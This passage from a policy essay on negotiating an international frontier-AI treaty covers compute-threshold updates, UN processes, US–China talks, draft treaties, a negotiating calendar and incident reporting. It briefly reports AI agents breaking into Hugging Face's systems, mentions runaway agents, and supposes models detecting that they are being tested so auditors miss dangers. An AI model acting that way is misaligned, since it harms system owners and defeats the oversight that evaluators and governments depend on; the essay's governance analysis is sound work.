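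In all four procedures, experts only report or propose, and governments can still vote a change down or object to it. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, even though its adjustments can bind states that voted against them. States have evidently been willing to accept quick changes when the subject was narrow and they knew in advance what a majority could impose on them.

Changing a compute threshold is more political than changing the colour of an aircraft light, because it affects which companies the rules cover. Even listing nerve agents on the chemical schedules led to rival proposals. The right to opt out also helps less than it did with Annex I. Sweden's aircraft lights made little difference to anyone else, but if the United States or China opted out of a lower threshold, most of the leading developers in that country would be exempt.

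One way to limit the delegation is to have governments agree on the future changes when they adopt the treaty. An annex might read:

A treaty could require developers to test any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. On 1 January each year, this threshold would fall to one-sixth of its previous value unless the Parties decided otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Each October, an expert panel would advise the Parties on whether one-sixth was still the right fraction. The threshold could not fall below 10^23 without an amendment to the treaty.

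A parliament that ratifies this text knows the lowest threshold it could face, and the experts only advise. The default also makes delay harder, since a state that wants to keep the threshold unchanged must persuade two-thirds of the parties. But cutting the threshold to one-sixth each year relies on an uncertain estimate of efficiency gains. If efficiency improved much more slowly than sixfold a year, the rule would soon cover many harmless models. The threshold would also reach its floor at the third cut, and governments would then have to negotiate again.

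The states with the most to lose may insist on a stronger safeguard. The convention on safety at sea lets states whose fleets make up half the world's shipping tonnage block a change. A similar rule for AI could count each state's share of the largest computing facilities. The United States could then probably block changes alone or with one or two allies, which supporters of strict rules would dislike. But if the veto applied only to departures from the yearly reductions, states could not use it to keep the threshold high.

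## A possible sequence for frontier AI, starting from the talks of 2026

Even a frontier AI treaty with a good procedure for updates has to be written first, and as of early December 2026 no international body has a mandate to write one. But governments have some earlier work to build on. During the year they opened a worldwide forum on AI, signed political statements about frontier models and heard company leaders ask the Security Council for common standards. The United States and China also began their own dialogue.

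### What exists at the end of 2026

The largest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), makes it a platform "to discuss" cooperation for up to two days a year and excludes military AI.

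Governments had considered giving the Dialogue a stronger task. A July 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". The final text, six weeks later, only requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these understandings will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027. The General Assembly may decide the Dialogue's future at the same review.

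The Geneva session produced little that a treaty drafter could use. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. None of these is a rule on testing or releasing frontier models. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* adds that governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which reduces its political weight.

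Before the Geneva talks, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A treaty on frontier AI that offered poorer countries no training, equipment or money would therefore probably struggle at the UN.

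Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a more specific text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and they ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

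The UN Secretary-General welcomed the call, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, as Hindustan Times (2026) reports. The leaders who signed also set no thresholds, deadline or meeting date.

Some campaigners think a treaty is the wrong place to start. Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws and make developers liable. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asks every country to license AI developers immediately and to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. National laws are usually quicker to pass than treaties, and a government can pass one while it negotiates,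 but a national law cannot oblige a foreign authority to share what it knows about an incident.

Two days after the leaders' call, four experts briefed a high-level meeting of the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they asked for:

- Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.
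- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and common standards for measuring what models can do.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common safety tests and a way to notify other countries of incidents that matter for global security.
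- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company AI agents had attacked in July, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did.

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, though they disagreed about much else. The UN Security Council could in theory impose a duty on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it.

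On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies. According to Libnanews (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluators would look at malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The French announcement mentioned no timetable or sanctions. Britain intends to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which could be useful because the United States and China are both members.

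The vote on the newest UN text shows how divided governments are. On 24 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, and reports that the resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December. It won 58% of the votes cast for or against, so it would have failed under the two-thirds rule that many treaty conferences use.

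| Process | Who takes part | What it produces | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assessments and thematic briefs | Permission to prescribe rules |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies and civil society | Summaries, then "common understandings" by September 2027 | A task of writing an instrument |
| Leaders' call of September | 22 leaders at its launch | A political statement | A draft, a deadline and a meeting |
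| Paris text of November | Governments and seven companies | Voluntary commitments | A timetable and sanctions |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchanges of views and an incident channel | A public definition of an incident |

Fact-finding has therefore begun, and there is some political support for a few common rules. The missing stages are a mandate to draft, a group that turns scientific findings into technical options, and a conference to receive the text.

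### The American and Chinese positions

The United States let the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue pass by consensus in August 2025. Less than six months later, it demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members and lost by 117 to two. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the US objection that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to AP (2026), the American delegate added that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She did offer support for cooperation on AI among like-minded countries, which leaves some room for a smaller agreement among allies.

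President Trump has gone further and rejected any slowdown. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

China is much friendlier to the UN process. It voted for the panel and, according to the Russian news site 72news, for Russia's resolution. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative opposed global governance of AI, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi has said AI must always remain under human control. China did not offer in any of these statements to cap its own training.

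China also wants wider access to technology, which the United States is unlikely to grant in exchange for safety rules. An analyst in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* sees more room for agreement on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. China worries that American companies could build powerful cyber tools and withhold them, leaving Chinese networks exposed. But it also sees AI agents as a chance to catch up, so it has reasons both to support rules and to keep them loose.

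### Two drafts from outside government

Experts could start from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for, and governments would prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The agreement would take effect in stages, and some staging is unavoidable because nobody can check a limit on training until governments have located the chips.

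An expert meeting could take draft articles from this text, together with a list of what inspectors would need to count. The ban on research is the most controversial part. It would keep a fixed cap from loosening so quickly, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre, and inspectors might have to watch researchers closely enough to alarm people who otherwise favour the treaty. The cap is also a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would halt most work at the frontier. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

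Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder, conditional AI safety treaty in 2025. It would allow training above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

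This proposal could supply a division of labour between national institutes and an international network, and a list of what auditors should examine. Its weak point is the condition, because experts would have to decide what makes a risk unacceptable, and the United States would have to let other countries' institutes help stop an American company's project. People who want an immediate halt also object that auditors may find the danger too late, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested.

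A convener should give experts both texts as sources of wording but adopt neither as the basis for negotiation. If the convener started from the superintelligence draft, many governments would see the meeting as a campaign to halt AI and stay away.

### An illustrative 18-month calendar

The calendar below, which runs from January 2027 to June 2028, is an illustration that no government has proposed. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. At the slowest of METR's three rates, it would still grow about sevenfold, so the experts have to examine the models twice.

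In this sequence, Norway and Finland are the conveners because they launched the leaders' call, and a coalition can start without anyone's permission. Waiting for a mandate from the UN review in September 2027 would use up half the available time, and the vote on Russia's resolution suggests that the mandate might never come.

| Step | Convener | Meeting days | Product | Go on only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
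| Mandate, January–February 2027 | Norway and Finland | 2 | A mandate to draft, with an end date, a voting rule and a named conference | 40 states join and one offers to host the conference |
| Fact-finding, March–June | A technical chair whom the coalition appoints | 10 | Technical options, with the evidence for each | The options pass a practical trial |
| Parallel drafting, May–October | A diplomatic chair | 12 | A chair's text, and an annex with the numbers left blank | No more than ten political choices remain open |
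| Open session and reading in capitals, November–January | The coalition, with every UN member invited | 5 | Written comments and a revised text | Two-thirds of the coalition could accept the main articles |
| Technical re-check, February–March 2028 | The technical chair | 3 | A completed annex and a list of what has changed | No main article depends on an outdated fact |
| Diplomatic conference, June | The host state | 15 | A treaty | Two-thirds of those voting approve it |

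The main choice at the mandate stage is the subject, because everything later depends on it. If fewer than 40 states join by the end of February, the coalition should stop and publish whatever it has agreed as a voluntary standard. About 40 states already supported a landmine ban when the CCW talks failed to produce one in 1996, and 40 is twice the number of countries that backed the leaders' call.

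In the fact-finding stage, the technical group should start from the UN panel's findings rather than reassess the science. It has to choose which questions need an answer before governments can adopt a treaty. Ten days is enough to answer only a few. If a trial fails, the group should recommend a narrower subject rather than more time, which would only give the models longer to change.

Drafting starts before the technical report is ready, because lawyers don't need the numbers to write articles on who owes a duty, how states join and how parties change the annex. They might base their draft on an option the technical group later rejects, so the two groups should meet at least once in June. The drafters must also decide what goes in the annex. The chair could brief other governments in New York in May, when many will have people there for the Global Dialogue, and seek a supportive General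 Assembly resolution in the autumn.

The chair then has to choose which objections to accept. A revision that satisfies a state that does not intend to join weakens the text without gaining a signatory, so the chair should ask each government whether the change it wants would lead it to sign.

With the re-check, the experts last examine the models about three months before the conference instead of about a year. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would grow less than twofold in three months, compared with tenfold in a year. The experts must either change a number or recommend dropping an article. They should have no power to reopen anything else, or governments that lost arguments in October will raise them again in February.

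At the conference, delegates would seek consensus and vote if that failed. The host has to choose when to stop bargaining and offer a package. Day ten would be sensible, since governments would then have a week to study the package and vote. If the package fails, the coalition should publish it with a list of the states that supported each article, so that a smaller group could still use it.

The calendar contains 47 meeting days, or less than ten weeks, compared with 43 weeks for the 1977 Protocols, so it suits only a short treaty. It ends when the treaty is adopted, and entry into force could take years more. The conference could shorten the wait by letting states apply the treaty provisionally before they ratify it, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits.

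### Running it on incident reporting

A narrow subject has a reasonable chance of getting through the first step. The leaders' call already mentions shared reporting of serious incidents, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for something similar. The mandate should leave out military systems, as the Global Dialogue does. The treaty would then leave some serious incidents uncovered, but a dispute about military secrecy could easily take up all twelve drafting days.

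The practical trial would test the definition. Officials from ten countries could each receive the same 20 past incidents and decide, without consulting one another, which they would report. If they all agreed on fewer than 16, the definition would need more work.

The invented rule in the opening section would do badly in such a trial. It covered only deaths, serious injuries and major damage to essential services, so OpenAI could have argued that its agents' attack on Hugging Face did not count, even though that attack did more than any other incident to prompt the calls of September 2026. The definition should therefore also cover an AI agent that enters someone else's computer system without permission, even if it does no damage.

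In the drafting stage, governments would have to decide what to share with one another. A full agent trace could help defenders in other countries understand an attack, but it might also contain trade secrets or show criminals how to repeat it. If 40 governments receive details of a software flaw before anyone has fixed it, one may well leak or use them. The text could require a short notice to every party within days, with the technical details to follow once the affected companies had fixed the flaw.

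The other dispute would be over capacity. Many governments have no agency that could understand a report from a frontier developer, let alone act on it. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker at the Geneva Dialogue asked for "minimum practical compatibility" in terminology, testing and incident reporting, with each country introducing the rules as its institutions allowed. A common reporting form, a shared secretariat and paid training would cost little compared with the benefit, and might win the votes of governments that put capacity-building first.

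This version of the process is most likely to fail in the autumn of 2027, over whether governments share incident reports with each other. If they cannot agree, they could keep the duty to report incidents to a national authority and exchange only yearly summaries. Such a treaty would be weaker but still useful, because many authorities now learn about incidents from the news.

The reporting duty begins when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report. The annex would also need minimum standards for monitoring, and the experts should update them at the re-check, since agents will probably work for longer without supervision by then. The rest of the re-check could be short, and the coalition might even hold the conference in early 2028.

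### Running it on limits to training

The broad subject fails at the first step because its mandate also requires both the United States and China to take part, and Trump's remarks in September make American participation very unlikely for now. On this calendar, the conveners would stop in February 2027.

Even if a serious incident persuaded Washington and Beijing to send experts, the process would next be likely to fail in June. In the practical trial, inspectors would have to find a hidden training run, a test that no intergovernmental group appears to have attempted. The Group of Scientific Experts took eight years to reach its first global trial of seismic monitoring. An AI group could move faster because data centres already exist and contain detailed computing records. Even so, four months might be enough to negotiate access to one site, but hardly enough to run a series of trials at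 American and Chinese sites.

The threshold number would also be difficult to set. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train in January 2027 would take about 7 × 10^23 by June 2028, roughly a fifteenth as many. A threshold set in the original mandate would be badly out of date by the time the conference opened, so the annex has blanks until the re-check. Even in the three months after the re-check, the computation needed would fall by more than a third.

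Even if the talks reached the conference, 15 days would not be enough. Delegates would have to settle whether military projects count, what happens to models that already exceed the limit, when the restrictions end, and how to treat countries that have not yet built a frontier industry and fear that they never will. Each of these issues could take a whole conference. Governments at Rome needed five weeks, after several years of preparation, to agree on a court that did not threaten anyone's economy.

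A more realistic goal for the 18 months is to prepare a treaty without negotiating it. A technical group could run detection trials in data centres in willing countries, publish how often hidden runs went undetected, and draft treaty articles with the numbers left blank. Governments could also agree to declare their largest computing sites. If the politics changed later, negotiators would already have methods that had been tested. Supporters of an immediate halt would find this far too slow, and if the dangers are as close as some of them believe, they are right. But skipping the preparation would not make governments that oppose a limit accept one sooner.

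### If the United States or China stays away

For incident reporting, the coalition should continue without either power. Each member could require any developer that sells in its market to report, including developers based in California or Shanghai. It could also require hospitals, banks and other organisations in its territory to report incidents that affect them. These reports would reveal some incidents that a foreign developer had kept quiet about, though usually not those inside the developer's laboratory.

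If the United States stays away, American companies may still cooperate. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the Paris commitments and would find it awkward to refuse a reporting form after asking for common systems. But an administration that regards the treaty as foreign control over AI could discourage companies from sending reports, or threaten tariffs against countries that punish them for not reporting.

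If China did not join, importing countries might have no sale to regulate, because several Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download. The coalition would then have to put more of the duty on the companies that run these models for customers. If China joined and the United States did not, American officials could more easily describe the treaty as a Chinese project. The coalition could reduce this risk by keeping Russia's language on monopolies out of the text.

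Negotiations on training limits should stop if either power leaves. A cap on only one power would mainly help the other's developers, and no government is likely to keep such a cap for long. The technical trials could continue, and both powers should be free to return to them as observers without endorsing a treaty.

### A direct agreement between the two

Direct talks between the United States and China are a rival route that bypasses the whole sequence. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) attributes this partly to a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs. In September they established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to the White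 House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened export limits on advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the leaders also wanted humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this would work.

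Only six months separated the May announcement from the Shenzhen meeting, which is fast by diplomatic standards. Two governments need no voting rule, and these two have authority over the companies that build almost all leading models. If limits on training ever come about, they will more likely begin in bilateral talks like these than in a conference of 160 states.

So far, however, the agreements are limited. InfoCom pointed out in September that the two sides had defined neither the incidents that would justify using the channel nor the information they would share. Trump also said he did not want to open American AI to China. A hotline can help in a crisis even without a definition of such incidents, but having one would make it much easier for an official to decide whether to call Beijing about a runaway agent.

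An agreement between two leaders is also easier to abandon. An American treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, so the leaders would probably choose a political commitment, which a successor could drop in a day. Without published terms, other countries could not tell whether either side was keeping it. They would also have no say over risks that affect their hospitals and banks.

The two routes could still help each other. A coalition that had tested a definition of a serious incident in ten countries could offer it to the two powers for their channel, without either having to join a treaty. That is probably the quickest way for a small expert group's work to influence the largest developers.

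An American and Chinese limit on training could also spread to other countries. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 began with three governments, and more than a hundred others later joined. The United States and China would need others to join, because developers could otherwise move their largest training runs to data centres abroad. Governments that host those data centres could ask for something in return, such as access to inspection results or a vote on future thresholds.
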